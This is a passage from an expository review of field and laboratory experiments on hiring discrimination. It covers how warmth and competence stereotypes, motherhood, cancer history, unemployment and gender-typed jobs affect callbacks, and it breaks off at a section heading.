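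General dislike of Arabs could also produce this pattern, even if employers had no beliefs about how warm or competent Arabs are. Suppose an applicant gets one point for each favourable paragraph and loses two for an Arabic name. Swedish applicants then score 0, 1 or 2, and Arab applicants score −2, −1 or 0. Suppose also that the chance of an interview rises steeply around 0 and levels off on either side. One favourable paragraph would then help a Swedish applicant, and a second would add little. An Arab applicant would gain little until he had both, which would give him the same chance as a Swedish applicant with neither.

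The 40% is also relative to an unusually bad letter, since few real applicants call themselves stubborn or say they don't need to excel. So it does not measure how much an applicant would gain by adding some praise to an ordinary letter. Carlsson nevertheless told The Local that foreign job seekers should "fight the stereotypes with your letter", for example by mentioning that they play football.

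### The experiment in five countries

Veit and colleagues tested something closer to that advice. Between 2016 and 2018, they sent 13,162 applications, one per employer, in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom. The jobs were cook, shop assistant, payroll clerk, receptionist, software developer and sales representative. About 30% of the applicants were natives without foreign roots, and the rest had European, Asian, or Middle Eastern and African backgrounds. Those with foreign roots had all been born in the country or arrived by age six, and had gone to school there, so employers had little reason to doubt their language skills.

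Half of the letters, chosen at random, included a warmth signal, in which the applicant claimed to be "a pleasant and warm person", a team player and attentive to other people's needs. Independently, half of the applications included a competence signal. In these, the applicant claimed to learn fast and work well under pressure, and mentioned training new colleagues, while the résumé listed extra duties in the previous job. Applications without a given signal left out the corresponding passages and did not describe the applicant as cold or lazy.

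Veit and colleagues expected signs of both warmth and competence to help applicants, and competence to help more, because friendliness is easier to fake than skill. They also expected warmth to matter more in jobs with customer contact, and competence to matter more in highly skilled jobs.

The Swedish team, Agerström and colleagues, expected Arab applicants to gain most from adding both signals, because the letter would supply what employers thought these applicants lacked. That should narrow the ethnic gap. Veit and colleagues expected negatively stereotyped groups to gain least, which should widen the gap, because people pay more attention to information that fits a stereotype. The stereotype content model is compatible with either prediction, since it describes what people believe about groups but not how they revise those beliefs when they learn about an individual.

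In the results, the ethnic gap neither narrowed nor widened detectably. Employers responded positively to 30% of all applications, and the estimated effects were:

| Feature of the application | Change in positive responses (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Competence signal | +1 |
| Warmth signal | 0 |
| European background, compared with native | −4 |
| Asian background, compared with native | −7 |
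| Middle Eastern or African background, compared with native | −9 |
| Male, compared with female | −5 |

The gain from the competence signal was marginally significant, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the data to correct for unequal group sizes. Neither signal's effect differed significantly by gender, ethnic group or type of job.

With 13,162 applications, the margin of error for each signal is roughly 1.6 percentage points, so neither paragraph can have helped the average applicant much. It is less certain whether the signals reduced discrimination. That test compares a signal's effect among about 4,000 natives with its effect among about 4,000 applicants of Middle Eastern or African background, which gives a margin of roughly 4 points. The researchers could therefore have missed a signal that closed a third of the 9-point gap.

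Veit and colleagues also looked for the Swedish pattern by comparing native men with men of Middle Eastern and North African background. The minority men gained most from showing both warmth and competence, and needed both to do as well as native men who showed only competence. Native men did slightly worse if they described themselves as warm. This resembles the Swedish result, but it comes from one of several subgroup comparisons, in data where the main test found no difference between ethnic groups.

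### Employers who stop at the name

One explanation for the weak effects is that employers never reached the signals. A name is usually the first thing an employer sees, and the paragraphs about warmth and competence come later. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Attention Discrimination*, developed a theory of how a name could affect the amount an employer reads. In their model, the employer combines a belief about the applicant's group with what the application shows:

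estimate = *w* × (what the application shows) + (1 − *w*) × (believed average of the group)

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1 and increases with how carefully the employer reads the application. Reading takes time, so employers read most carefully when doing so is most likely to change their decision. Employers who reject most applicants therefore read more about people from groups they think well of, because those people seem more likely to be worth interviewing.

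For example, suppose an employer invites anyone with an estimated score above 65, and believes that the majority averages 60 and a minority averages 50. Two applicants, one from each group, each send an application that would show a score of 70. If the employer reads both carefully (*w* = 0.8), the estimates are 68 and 66, and both applicants get an interview. If the employer only skims the minority applicant's résumé (*w* = 0.2), that applicant's estimate falls to 54. The stereotype then keeps the applicant from getting an interview, even though the résumé contained enough evidence to overcome it.

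The model predicts the opposite when most applicants are accepted, as in the housing market Bartoš and colleagues studied. A landlord inclined to accept applicants learns more from checking the ones they might refuse.

To test both predictions, the researchers emailed employers and landlords links to applicants' résumés or personal websites, and recorded whether they opened the links and how much they viewed. Employers in the Czech Republic and Germany put more effort into reading the résumés of majority applicants, while Czech landlords looked up more about minority applicants. The landlord result helps rule out simple avoidance of minorities, which would have led people to read less about them in both markets.

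Bartoš and colleagues point out that inattention could also explain why better résumés helped White applicants more than Black ones in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. It explains the results in the five countries less convincingly. If employers had stopped reading only when they saw a foreign name, the signals should still have helped native applicants. But signals of competence helped natives only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and signals of warmth, if anything, slightly hurt them. In Sweden, a better letter did help Arab applicants, so at least some employers must have read past the name.

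Employers may instead have skimmed everyone's letter, and Veit and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out. When they showed the applications to people in a German online survey, the warmth signal made applicants seem warmer and the competence signal made them seem more competent. But the effects were small, and a survey participant has more reason to read carefully than an employer with a pile of applications.

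### Whether employers believe the letter

Alternatively, employers may have read the signals but not believed them. Anyone can write that their colleagues find them warm, and an applicant who stresses it may seem boastful. The competence signal included more concrete evidence, such as training new staff, and did slightly better than the warmth signal. But the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .196), so it provides little support for this explanation.

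The Swedish experiment may have had larger effects because it included unfavourable descriptions. An employer has good reason to believe an applicant who admits to being stubborn, since the applicant gains nothing by making it up. Psychologists have also argued that signs of coldness are more informative than signs of warmth, because an unfriendly person can act friendly when it is useful. If either explanation is right, the Swedish letters mattered mainly because the unfavourable ones put employers off.

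Comparing the two experiments cannot test this, because they also differed in country, job, ethnic group and date. A single experiment could test it by randomly adding a favourable, neutral or unfavourable paragraph to each letter. If applicants with neutral letters did about as well as those with favourable ones, the Swedish effect would be a penalty for unfavourable letters, and advising minority applicants to praise themselves would help them little.

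### Whether individual information overrides the stereotype

Stereotypes of warmth and competence may still cause discrimination, despite the five-country result. The signals hardly helped native applicants either, so they may not have changed employers' opinions of anyone. An experiment can show how employers treat minority applicants they believe are warm and competent only if the signals convince them.

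The Swedish result is more informative, because the letters clearly influenced employers. A warm and competent Swedish applicant still received more invitations than an equally warm and competent Arab one. Bartoš and colleagues' formula shows that this gap need not come from dislike. If two applicants send the same letter and the employer gives both the same weight *w*, the employer's estimates of them will still differ by (1 − *w*) times the believed difference between their groups. Unless the employer relies on the letter completely (*w* = 1), some of the gap will remain even if the stereotype is its only cause.

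A laboratory experiment in Carlsson's thesis tested whether stereotypes persist when people have better evidence than self-praise. Eighty students read about people who had supposedly taken a puzzle test and an empathy test, and predicted their later scores. When a Greek and a German had identical earlier scores, the students expected the German to do better on the puzzles and the Greek to show more empathy. This matched common stereotypes of Germans as competent but cold and Greeks as warm but less competent. Another 136 students made the same kind of distinction between lawyers and preschool teachers.

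One test score is imperfect evidence of how someone will do next time, so it can be reasonable to combine it with other beliefs. Carlsson's claim that the students already had the right answer and partly ignored it is therefore too strong. Still, the experiment shows that a measured score does not necessarily override a stereotype. It is also better evidence of specific beliefs than either hiring experiment, because the favoured group changed with the trait. Someone who simply preferred Germans to Greeks would have favoured Germans on both tests.

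The hiring data contain only indirect evidence of this kind. The penalties in Veit and colleagues' experiment were largest for groups that Westerners tend to see as both cold and incompetent, smaller for Asians, and smallest for Europeans. This order fits the stereotype content model. But the researchers did not measure what the employers believed, and employers who simply preferred people culturally similar to themselves could have produced a similar order.

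Employers may also have doubts that neither signal addressed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Recruiters Change Interview Questions Based on Applicant's Ethnicity, Researchers Find* describes an experiment at Lund University in which professional recruiters prepared interview questions. They wrote more questions about fitting in with the culture and the group, including how far the applicant had adopted the prevailing norms and values, when the applicant had an Arabic-sounding name, and more about suitability for the job when the name sounded Swedish. An employer with such concerns could still hesitate to interview an Arab applicant who seemed friendly and hardworking.

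## Applicants seen as less competent: mothers, cancer survivors and the unemployed

The Swedish and five-country experiments recorded whether employers replied to an application, but not what they thought of the applicant. To find out whether stereotypes affect decisions by changing how competent applicants seem, researchers have to ask the same people to judge an applicant's competence and make the decision. Researchers have done this for parents and unemployed people, mostly with students or online participants instead of real employers.

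### What a baby does to a consultant's image

Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2004), in *When Professionals Become Mothers, Warmth Doesn't Cut the Ice*, asked 122 Princeton students to imagine that they were clients of the consulting firm McKinsey. The students read profiles of three consultants, one of whom, called either Kate or Dan, was 32 and had an MBA. Some profiles added that the consultant and his or her spouse had recently had their first baby. The students rated competence and warmth from 1 to 7. On the same scale, they rated how likely they were to request the consultant, to recommend a promotion and to recommend further training, and the researchers averaged these three ratings.

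| Consultant | Competence | Warmth | Request, promote and train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate, with a baby | 5.03 | 5.39 | 4.16 |
| Kate, no baby mentioned | 5.44 | 4.89 | 4.86 |
| Dan, with a baby | 5.29 | 5.11 | 4.81 |
| Dan, no baby mentioned | 5.19 | 4.63 | 4.62 |

Both parents seemed warmer after having a baby, but only Kate seemed less competent and lost support. Students were more willing to support consultants they thought competent (r = .54). Warmth had a weaker correlation with support (r = .20), which fell to .00 when the researchers held competence constant, so seeming warmer didn't help Kate win support.

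The drop in perceived competence is less certain than the other findings. It was only marginally significant (p = .08), and students did not rate Kate the mother significantly below Dan the father. Several students said afterwards that they had marked the mother down because she worked from home three days a week, but all four versions of the profile mentioned this arrangement, and nobody complained about it in the other three.

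The finding that warmth didn't matter may also apply only to consulting, a high-status job that people associate with ability. Cuddy and her co-authors cite an earlier study in which powerful interviewers wanted to socialise with applicants they found warm, but were no more likely to hire them.

### The motherhood penalty in the laboratory

In *Getting a Job* (2007), the sociologists Correll, Benard and Paik proposed that employers doubt a mother's commitment as well as her ability. In their account, Americans expect a good mother to always be available to her children and an ideal worker to always be available to the employer. Fathers don't face this conflict because people see earning a living as part of being a good father.

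In the laboratory experiment, 188 students each assessed two applicants for a job running a company's marketing department. The researchers told the students that their opinions would influence a real hiring decision. The applicants were of the same sex and race, and 60 other students had found no significant difference between the two résumés. One applicant's file mentioned two children and a post in a parent-teacher association, while the other's mentioned a neighbourhood association and no children. The researchers switched which résumé belonged to the parent, so that any small difference in quality would even out.

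| Average rating or recommendation | Mothers | Childless women | Fathers | Childless men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.75 | 5.51 | 5.44 |
| Commitment (percentile among employees) | 67 | 79 | 79 | 74 |
| Exam percentile required | 72 | 68 | 67 | 67 |
| Days late allowed per month | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Starting salary | $137,000 | $148,000 | $150,000 | $144,000 |
| Recommended for management training | 69% | 86% | 94% | 85% |
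| Recommended for hire | 47% | 84% | 73% | 62% |

Mothers did significantly worse than childless women on every measure. Fathers did significantly better than childless men on commitment, lateness and salary. Male and female students penalised mothers about equally, and the penalty applied to both Black and White mothers.

The 37-point gap in hiring recommendations would probably be smaller if people judged applicants one at a time. Most students recommended only one of their two applicants, so choosing the childless woman usually meant rejecting the mother. Childless women also did much better than childless men, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that students may have considered a woman without children unusually dedicated, or praised her to make up for marking down the mother. Mothers were 15 points behind childless men.

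The stricter exam and lateness standards for mothers are compatible with both bias and statistical discrimination. Correll and colleagues attribute them to bias and argue that statistical discrimination would not produce them. But an evaluator who expects less of mothers on average, and combines that belief with the evidence as in Bartoš and colleagues' formula, would also need a higher exam score from a mother to reach the same estimate.

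### How mediation analysis works

Correll and colleagues then estimated how much of the penalty came from the lower ratings of competence and commitment. Their method, mediation analysis, compares two regressions. The first estimates how much motherhood lowers an outcome such as the recommended salary. The second does the same while holding the ratings constant, in effect comparing mothers with other applicants whom the students rated as equally competent and committed. If the penalty is smaller in the second regression, the ratings statistically account for the difference.

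In the first regression, being a parent raised a man's recommended salary by about $4,500 and lowered a woman's by about $11,400, a difference of $15,900. Holding competence and commitment constant reduced this difference by 46%, to $8,500. It also reduced the penalty for mothers by 42% for hiring, 37% for promotion and 31% for management training.

This does not prove that the low ratings caused the low salaries. The researchers can be confident that motherhood lowered both, because they assigned it at random, but they did not assign the ratings at random. Disapproval of working mothers might have led a student to give a mother both a low competence rating and a low salary, and the researchers would then have attributed the whole effect to competence. Students might also have made up their minds early and chosen ratings to match. That is a little less likely for competence, which they rated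 before making any recommendation, but they rated commitment on the same form as their salary and hiring recommendations.

The estimate could also be too low, because a few rating scales measure a person's opinion imperfectly, and whatever they miss is counted as unexplained. A better test would vary how competent a mother seems and check whether the penalty changes, as Correll and colleagues recommend. They suggest that some evaluators may think a mother is perfectly able but should be at home. That would be a prescriptive stereotype, a belief about how members of a group ought to behave, and proof of competence would not remove it.

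In the same experiment, students recommended paying applicants with Black names about $6,800 less, although they did not rate them as less competent or less committed. Either something other than perceived competence lowered the offers, or students were unwilling to record a low opinion of Black applicants on a questionnaire.

### Parents who apply to real employers

To test real employers, Correll and colleagues sent 1,276 applications to 638 marketing and business jobs advertised in a newspaper in a large northeastern American city. Each employer received applications from two women or two men, and one applicant in each pair appeared to be a parent.

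| Applicant | Callbacks | Applications | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers | 10 | 320 | 3.1% |
| Childless women | 21 | 320 | 6.6% |
| Fathers | 16 | 318 | 5.0% |
| Childless men | 9 | 318 | 2.8% |

Childless women received about twice as many callbacks as mothers, a statistically significant difference. Fathers received more callbacks than childless men, but that difference could be due to chance. The résumés listed parents as officers of a parent-teacher association and the others as officers of a college alumni association, which might impress a business employer more. But the men's résumés differed in the same way, and the fathers still received more callbacks.

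The comparison between mothers and childless women is based on only 31 callbacks. If the two groups are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.4-point gap is roughly 0.1 to 6.8 points, so the true penalty could be tiny or very large. Mothers also did no worse than childless men. Because employers did not rate the applicants, the experiment cannot show whether they doubted mothers' competence.

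Later experiments have not consistently found a penalty. For *Do Employers Prefer Fathers?* (2017), Erlandsson, Magnus Bygren and others answered 2,144 job advertisements in 14 occupations in Sweden to test whether employers discriminate by sex and parenthood, and whether this depends on the qualifications a job requires. They found little evidence of hiring discrimination, according to the sociology magazine Contexts. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) pooled 306 correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020. Across the eight that tested mothers, the callback ratio was 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.04. The penalty is therefore much smaller than in Correll and colleagues' experiment, where the ratio was 0.48, and there may be no penalty at all. These mixed results are consistent with Gallo and colleagues' finding that the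 link between ratings and callbacks changed direction across studies of parenthood.

National differences may be part of the reason. Hipp (2019), in *Do hiring practices penalize women and benefit men for having children?*, contrasts the penalty for mothers in the United States, a liberal market economy, with its absence in Sweden, a social-democratic welfare state. Comparing mothers with childless women may also miss discrimination, because employers who worry about parental leave may have as much reason to avoid a childless woman of 30 as a mother. Bygren, Erlandsson and Gähler (2025), in *The When and Whereabouts of Gender Hiring Discrimination*, point out that an average over many occupations can hide discrimination in some of them, and that studies usually have too few applications to detect it once researchers split up the results.

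### Applicants with a history of cancer

Cancer survivors face a stereotype similar to that of mothers. For *Selection BIAS* (2016), Martinez, White and colleagues asked about 70 online participants how society views cancer survivors in the workplace. On a scale from 1 to 5, survivors averaged 3.96 for warmth and 3.54 for competence, compared with 3.26 and 4.08 for white people and 3.01 and 2.12 for poor people. The researchers place survivors in the warm but incompetent group. It would be more accurate to say that survivors are seen as more warm than competent, because their competence score is above the middle of the scale and far above that of poor people.

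For the field study, five assistants applied in person for jobs at 121 shops in three American shopping malls. Before each visit, a colleague put a hat on the applicant and handed over a résumé. In about half of the visits, the hat had "Cancer Survivor" on the front, and the résumé included a note that a gap in employment was due to cancer, now in remission for a year. In the others, the hat was plain and the résumé had no such note. The applicants avoided looking at the résumé or at any mirror, so they didn't know which version they were presenting.

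Managers were about equally likely to let people apply whether or not they presented as cancer survivors. But applicants who unknowingly presented as survivors rated the managers as less friendly and less interested (3.21 against 2.34 on a seven-point scale of negative treatment). They received callbacks from 21.3% of shops, compared with 36.7% for other applicants. This difference of nine callbacks was significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that survivors might do better. The evidence for colder treatment is much stronger (p < .001).

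Friendliness should matter more in a shop assistant than in a consultant, so this is a fairer test of whether warmth helps applicants, and the warm stereotype still didn't help. It is less clear that doubts about competence hurt the survivors, because Martinez and colleagues measured the stereotype in one sample and the treatment in another, and so could not link a manager's opinion to that manager's behaviour. Managers may have worried about sick leave or a relapse, or found it strange that an applicant would disclose an illness on a hat. They may also have reacted to the gap in employment, which only the survivors' résumés mentioned.

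### Applicants without a job

Okoroji, Gleibs and Howard (2023), in *Inferring incompetence from employment status*, tested the effect of an employment gap without any illness. They recruited British adults with experience of hiring, 183 in one experiment and 278 in a preregistered repeat. Each participant read one CV for a job as an assistant manager. The applicant had either been in the latest job since March 2016 or left it about two years before the experiment. The researchers adjusted earlier dates so that both versions of the CV showed the same years of experience, and left out the applicant's name.

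In the first experiment, willingness to interview averaged 5.90 out of 7 for the employed applicant and 5.49 for the unemployed one. In the second, the averages were 5.79 and 5.48. In both experiments, participants were also less willing to hire the unemployed applicant. These differences are modest, and most participants would have been happy to interview either applicant. The salary gap was £735 in the first experiment but only £83 in the second.

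The first experiment shows the arithmetic of mediation:

- Unemployment lowered willingness to interview by 0.418 points in total.
- It lowered perceived competence by 0.227 points. (The paper's table implies a much larger drop, apparently because of a misprint.)
- Among applicants with the same employment status, each extra point of competence went with 1.12 more points of willingness to interview.
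- The part that runs through competence is therefore 0.227 × 1.12 = 0.254.
- The remaining 0.418 − 0.254 = 0.164 is the direct effect, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the second experiment, the effect through perceived competence was 0.354, slightly larger than the total effect of 0.306. Okoroji and colleagues conclude that perceived competence fully explains why participants passed over the unemployed applicant. The objection to Correll and colleagues' analysis also applies here, because the researchers did not randomly assign the competence ratings.

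The second experiment also weakens the case that competence in particular was responsible. The two applicants did not differ significantly in perceived warmth or morality in the first experiment, but in the second, the unemployed applicant scored 0.37 points lower on warmth and 0.34 lower on morality, about the same as the drop in competence. Participants may have formed a worse impression of the unemployed applicant overall, so warmth or morality might have "explained" the result about as well as competence did.

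### Whether a warm stereotype protects applicants

Lippens and colleagues' pooled results can be used to compare whole groups. In the stereotype content model, elderly and disabled people are the standard examples of groups that seem warm but not competent. If seeming warm protected applicants, elderly and disabled applicants should do better than applicants from groups that employers see as both cold and incompetent.

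| Applicants | Experiments | Callback ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 13 | 0.56 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Older | 17 | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Less physically attractive | 9 | 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.84 |
| Ethnic minorities, all groups | 143 | 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Arab, Maghrebi or Middle Eastern | 31 | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| East or South-East Asian | 11 | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.76 |
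| Mothers | 8 | 0.90 | 0.79 to 1.04 |

Disabled and older applicants did at least as badly as ethnic minorities on average, and about as badly as Arab applicants. But the estimate for disability is unstable. Leaving out one experiment raises the ratio for physical disability from 0.54 to 0.75, and the ten disability experiments completed since 2011 average 0.69. The age penalty is more certain, although it is larger in Europe (0.52) than in the United States (0.69).

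These ratios come from different jobs and countries, and Lippens and colleagues do not try to explain the differences between groups. An employer may reject disabled applicants because of the expected cost of adapting the workplace, or older ones because they will retire sooner. The "older" applicants were between 37 and 56 in the European experiments and between 50 and 66 in the American ones, and the stereotype of elderly people may hardly apply to someone of 47.

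There is no sign that being seen as warm protects applicants from rejection. This fits the reading of the BIAS map that treats hiring as passive behavior, which depends on perceived competence.

But on that reading, groups seen as competent but cold should do well, yet East and South-East Asian applicants had a ratio of 0.57. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the stereotype of Asians as competent and cold comes largely from American research, and only two of the eleven experiments took place in the Americas. The ratio in those two was milder, at 0.78. Employers may also have doubted the applicants' language skills. Still, a reputation for competence did not visibly protect these applicants either. Employers with plenty of applicants may reject anyone who raises a doubt about either ability or character, and a good reputation for one would then do little to offset doubts about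 the other.

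## Women, men and the gender type of the job

A stereotype's effect may depend on the job, because a trait can be essential in one job and irrelevant in another. Psychologists who study gender have long built their theories around this possibility, arguing that an employer who thinks well of women in general may still reject a woman who seems wrong for the job.

### Fit between the applicant and the job

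People tend to associate men with agentic traits, such as assertiveness, and women with communal ones, such as kindness. Di Stasio and Larsen (2020) point out in *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace* that people also treat these two kinds of traits as opposites, so they expect women to lack drive and men to lack feeling.

The psychologist Madeline Heilman proposed in 1983 that employers compare such stereotypes with the traits they think a job needs. In her lack-of-fit model, employers infer those traits partly from the sex of the people who usually do the job. If the traits don't match the stereotype of an applicant's sex, the employer expects the applicant to perform badly. The model therefore predicts a disadvantage for women who apply to be engineers and for men who apply to be nurses. In 2002, Alice Eagly and Steven Karau published role congruity theory, a similar argument about social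 roles in general and leadership in particular.

Lack of fit concerns beliefs about what women and men are like. Employers may also hold prescriptive stereotypes about how women and men ought to behave, as Correll and colleagues suspected some evaluators did about mothers. Evidence that a woman is assertive should help her if the employer only doubted her drive, but it will count against her if the employer thinks women ought to be gentle.

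### The penalty for assertive women

In *Feminized Management and Backlash Toward Agentic Women* (1999), Laurie Rudman and Peter Glick had participants judge male and female applicants for a managerial job who came across as agentic, communal or a mixture of the two. One version of the job description listed typically masculine qualities, and the other also listed social skill. Participants thought agentic women were less socially skilled than equally agentic men, but this made them less willing to hire the women only when the job required social skill. Communal applicants of either sex received low hiring ratings for both versions of the job, so a woman could not avoid the problem simply by being communal.

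Rudman and Glick repeated the experiment with Rutgers University students in *Prescriptive Gender Stereotypes and Backlash Toward Agentic Women* (2001). The students again discriminated against the agentic woman when the job called for social skill, because they did not think her nice enough. A simple theory of fit would predict the reverse, since a job that needs social skill ought to favour women. The students did not discriminate against women who were both agentic and nice.

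A prescriptive stereotype could explain the results, but so could a difference in expectations. Participants may have expected women to be nicer than men and therefore judged the same behaviour more harshly in a woman, without thinking she had broken a rule. Evaluators who judge each person against what they expect of that person's group are using shifting standards, which matter more in performance reviews.

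### Criteria that suit the preferred candidate

Evaluators can also change how much weight they give each quality. In *Competent Yet Out in the Cold* (2008), Julie Phelan, Corinne Moss-Racusin and Rudman had 428 people rate agentic and communal applicants for a managerial job. Ratings of social skill predicted hiring ratings better than ratings of competence did for agentic women, but competence was the better predictor for all other applicants. Participants therefore seemed to give the most weight to the quality they thought agentic women lacked. Agentic men also came across as competent, yet competence was still the better predictor for them, so the result for agentic women is unlikely to have arisen just because their competence ratings were too uniformly high to predict anything.

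Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found a similar process in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In one experiment, participants judged applicants for police chief who had either experience on the street or a good education. They rated a strength as more important to the job when a man had it, although they did not think that the men and women had different strengths. For a professorship in women's studies, a stereotypically female job, participants adjusted the criteria in favour of women.

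When participants had to commit to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. This remedy is practical because it should work whether people bend criteria without noticing or use them as an excuse. The result may also explain why Braun and colleagues found that extra credentials narrowed gaps only in jobs with little room for judgement, since employers with firm criteria have less to adjust.

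However, these are laboratory results, and attitudes have changed since. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), which Uhlmann co-wrote, names four explanations that new experiments on hiring men and women need to tell apart. Evaluators may want to discriminate, may follow their expectations about each sex, may want to favour women for ideological reasons, or may guess what the researchers are testing and answer accordingly. The last is a particular problem in experiments on professors, who know how such studies work.

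### The dispute about science faculty

In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012) asked 127 science professors at American research universities to assess an application for a laboratory manager job. The applications differed only in the name, John or Jennifer. Professors rated John as more competent and were more willing to hire and mentor him. They also suggested a salary of about $30,200 for him and $26,500 for Jennifer. They liked Jennifer more, but here too warmth did not make up for doubts about competence.

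Three years later, *National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women* (Williams and Ceci, 2015) reported the opposite result from five experiments on hiring assistant professors. Professors in biology, engineering, economics and psychology preferred a woman to an equally qualified man by about two to one, except for male economists, who showed no such preference.

| | Moss-Racusin and colleagues | Williams and Ceci |
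|---|---|---|
| Job | Laboratory manager, for a graduate with a bachelor's degree | Tenure-track assistant professor |
| Applicant's record | Promising but mixed | Excellent |
| What a professor saw | One applicant | Usually a shortlist with a man and a woman of equal merit |
| Preference | Man | Woman |

The results may differ because a mixed record leaves more to guess than an excellent one, which gives stereotypes more influence. A professor might doubt an average female student but not a woman who has already earned a doctorate and published well. Professors may also have guessed from the shortlist that the study was about gender, but professors still preferred women in an experiment where each rated only one applicant.

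A later replication makes this explanation less convincing. Honeycutt, Lewis and colleagues, in *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, reused the 2012 materials with a broader sample of professors in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In every study they found a bias in favour of the woman, though it was smaller than the 2012 bias against her. According to a post on a co-author's blog, *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, the studies included over 1,100 professors, about nine times the original sample.

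The job and the quality of the application were the same as in 2012, so neither can explain the reversal. The original result may have been a fluke, or professors' attitudes may have changed. Some professors may also have recognised the original experiment, which is famous. The replication is much better evidence about professors now than the original, but it cannot show what professors would have done in 2012.

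In *Gender biases in assistant professor recruitment*, Solga, Rusconi and Hofmeister (2025) found a small advantage for women in a similar experiment with 1,857 professors at German universities. When professors thought the applicants equally qualified, women's advantage was larger in mathematics and physics than in the other disciplines, although lack of fit predicts that women should do worst there. Solga and colleagues attribute the larger advantage to pressure to hire more women. They also found that winning a research grant helped women less than men in those fields, so professors may still have judged the same achievement differently.

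Such norms can change. In *Reversing Bias Rather Than Eliminating It*, Stewart-Williams discusses a study by Wu and Dasgupta in which academics favoured Black and female candidates. Wu and Dasgupta warn that the result may no longer hold after the American government turned against diversity policies in 2025. Stewart-Williams expects it to hold, because professors' own values have probably not changed.

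Hypothetical choices are weak evidence about real appointments, so the economist Shulamit Kahn joined Ceci and Williams in an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree review the evidence together. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Has Academia Become More Gender-Fair for Women?*, the three found that women who apply for tenure-track jobs are often more likely than men to be hired. But outside hiring, according to a second summary, *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science*, students give female teachers worse ratings even when the students learn just as much.

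Real hiring rates can also mislead if women apply only when they are very well qualified, because they will then succeed more often than men even if committees are neutral. Critics of the review also argue that advertisements that ask for stereotypically masculine traits, such as competitiveness, may discourage women from applying. The evidence still gives little support to the idea that committees generally prefer men for tenure-track jobs, but it does not show that women and men face the same obstacles to getting them.

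### Bias in 57 field experiments

Science faculty are an unusual group of employers. *Gender composition predicts gender bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) provided a broader test by reanalysing 57 correspondence experiments and similar studies that had randomly varied applicants' sex. On average, being a woman raised the chance of a positive response by 1.2 percentage points. The estimates favoured women in 37 of the 57 studies and men in others.

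Galos and Coppock then calculated the effect separately for each occupation in each study and compared it with the proportion of women who worked in that occupation. If *x* is that proportion, from 0 to 1, their estimate of the advantage of being a woman is:

advantage = −3.02 + 8.15*x* percentage points

In an occupation with no women, a woman's chance of a callback is about 3 percentage points lower than a man's. In an occupation with only women, it is about 5 points higher. The chances are equal where about 37% of workers are women. Women's chances relative to men's rose with the share of women at nearly the same rate when Galos and Coppock compared only experiments from the same country or year.

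Lack of fit predicts this, but so do other explanations. Managers may prefer applicants of their own sex, or may want to avoid friction in a team of men or of women. Galos and Coppock treat the proportion of women as a sign of whatever causes the bias, and acknowledge that the experiments cannot identify the cause.

The line also shows only the average effect for occupations with a given proportion of women. In their model, the true effect varies between such occupations, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If that variation follows a normal curve, roughly one in five estimates for all-male occupations would still favour women, even without chance error.

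### How opposite biases cancel out

The average gap between men's and women's callback rates can be near zero even when every employer discriminates. Suppose a researcher sends 600 applications from men and 600 from women. Two-thirds of each group go to jobs in an occupation where 10% of workers are women, and the rest go to one where 90% are. Men receive callbacks from 20% of employers in both. By Galos and Coppock's equation, women's callback rate is 2.2 percentage points lower than men's in the first occupation and 4.3 points higher in the second, so the average gap across all applications is close to zero.

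| Women in the occupation | Applications from each sex | Callbacks for men | Callbacks for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 80 | 71 |
| 90% | 200 | 40 | 49 |
| Total | 600 | 120 | 120 |

The researcher would report no discrimination on average. If the numbers of applications were reversed, the same employers would appear to favour women by 2 points. The average therefore depends on which jobs the researcher chose.

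Bygren and colleagues' warning about small samples applies here too. Galos and Coppock estimated a slope for each of the 37 studies that covered enough occupations, and only seven of those slopes were statistically significant.

### Changes since the 1970s

Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2023), in *On the trajectory of discrimination*, pooled 361,645 applications from 85 field experiments conducted between 1976 and 2020. Their results are odds ratios, which divide men's odds of a callback by women's. The odds are the number of applications that received a callback divided by the number that did not. According to Dolan (2024), in *Anti-women bias in job application outcomes has declined over time*, the ratio was 0.91 overall, 0.75 in female-typed jobs and 0.97 in male-typed and balanced jobs combined. With a ratio of 0.75, for example, 20% of men receive a callback if 25% of women do.

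Before 1991, employers favoured men, particularly in male-typed jobs. This bias declined, and Schaerer and colleagues report that from 2009 onwards it had disappeared or slightly reversed in male-typed and balanced jobs. The bias against men in female-typed jobs remained stable. The 312 academics and 499 members of the American public who were asked to predict these trends overestimated the remaining bias against women and did not foresee that bias against men would persist.

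These results seem to conflict with Galos and Coppock's estimate that women still lose about 3 points in all-male occupations. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers grouped the jobs. Galos and Coppock's equation gives women an advantage of about 1 point in an occupation that is half female, so combining balanced jobs with male-typed ones would hide some of the bias in the male-typed jobs. Their equation also combines experiments from different decades, and the bias may have been larger in the early ones. The penalty against men in female-typed jobs is the more secure of the two findings, because both analyses agree on it.

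Lack of fit does not by itself explain why only one of the two biases declined. Many employers have tried to recruit women into male-dominated jobs, while few have tried as hard to recruit men into nursing or childcare. People may also have come to see women as more agentic without coming to see men as warmer. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using callbacks alone.

### The American experiments

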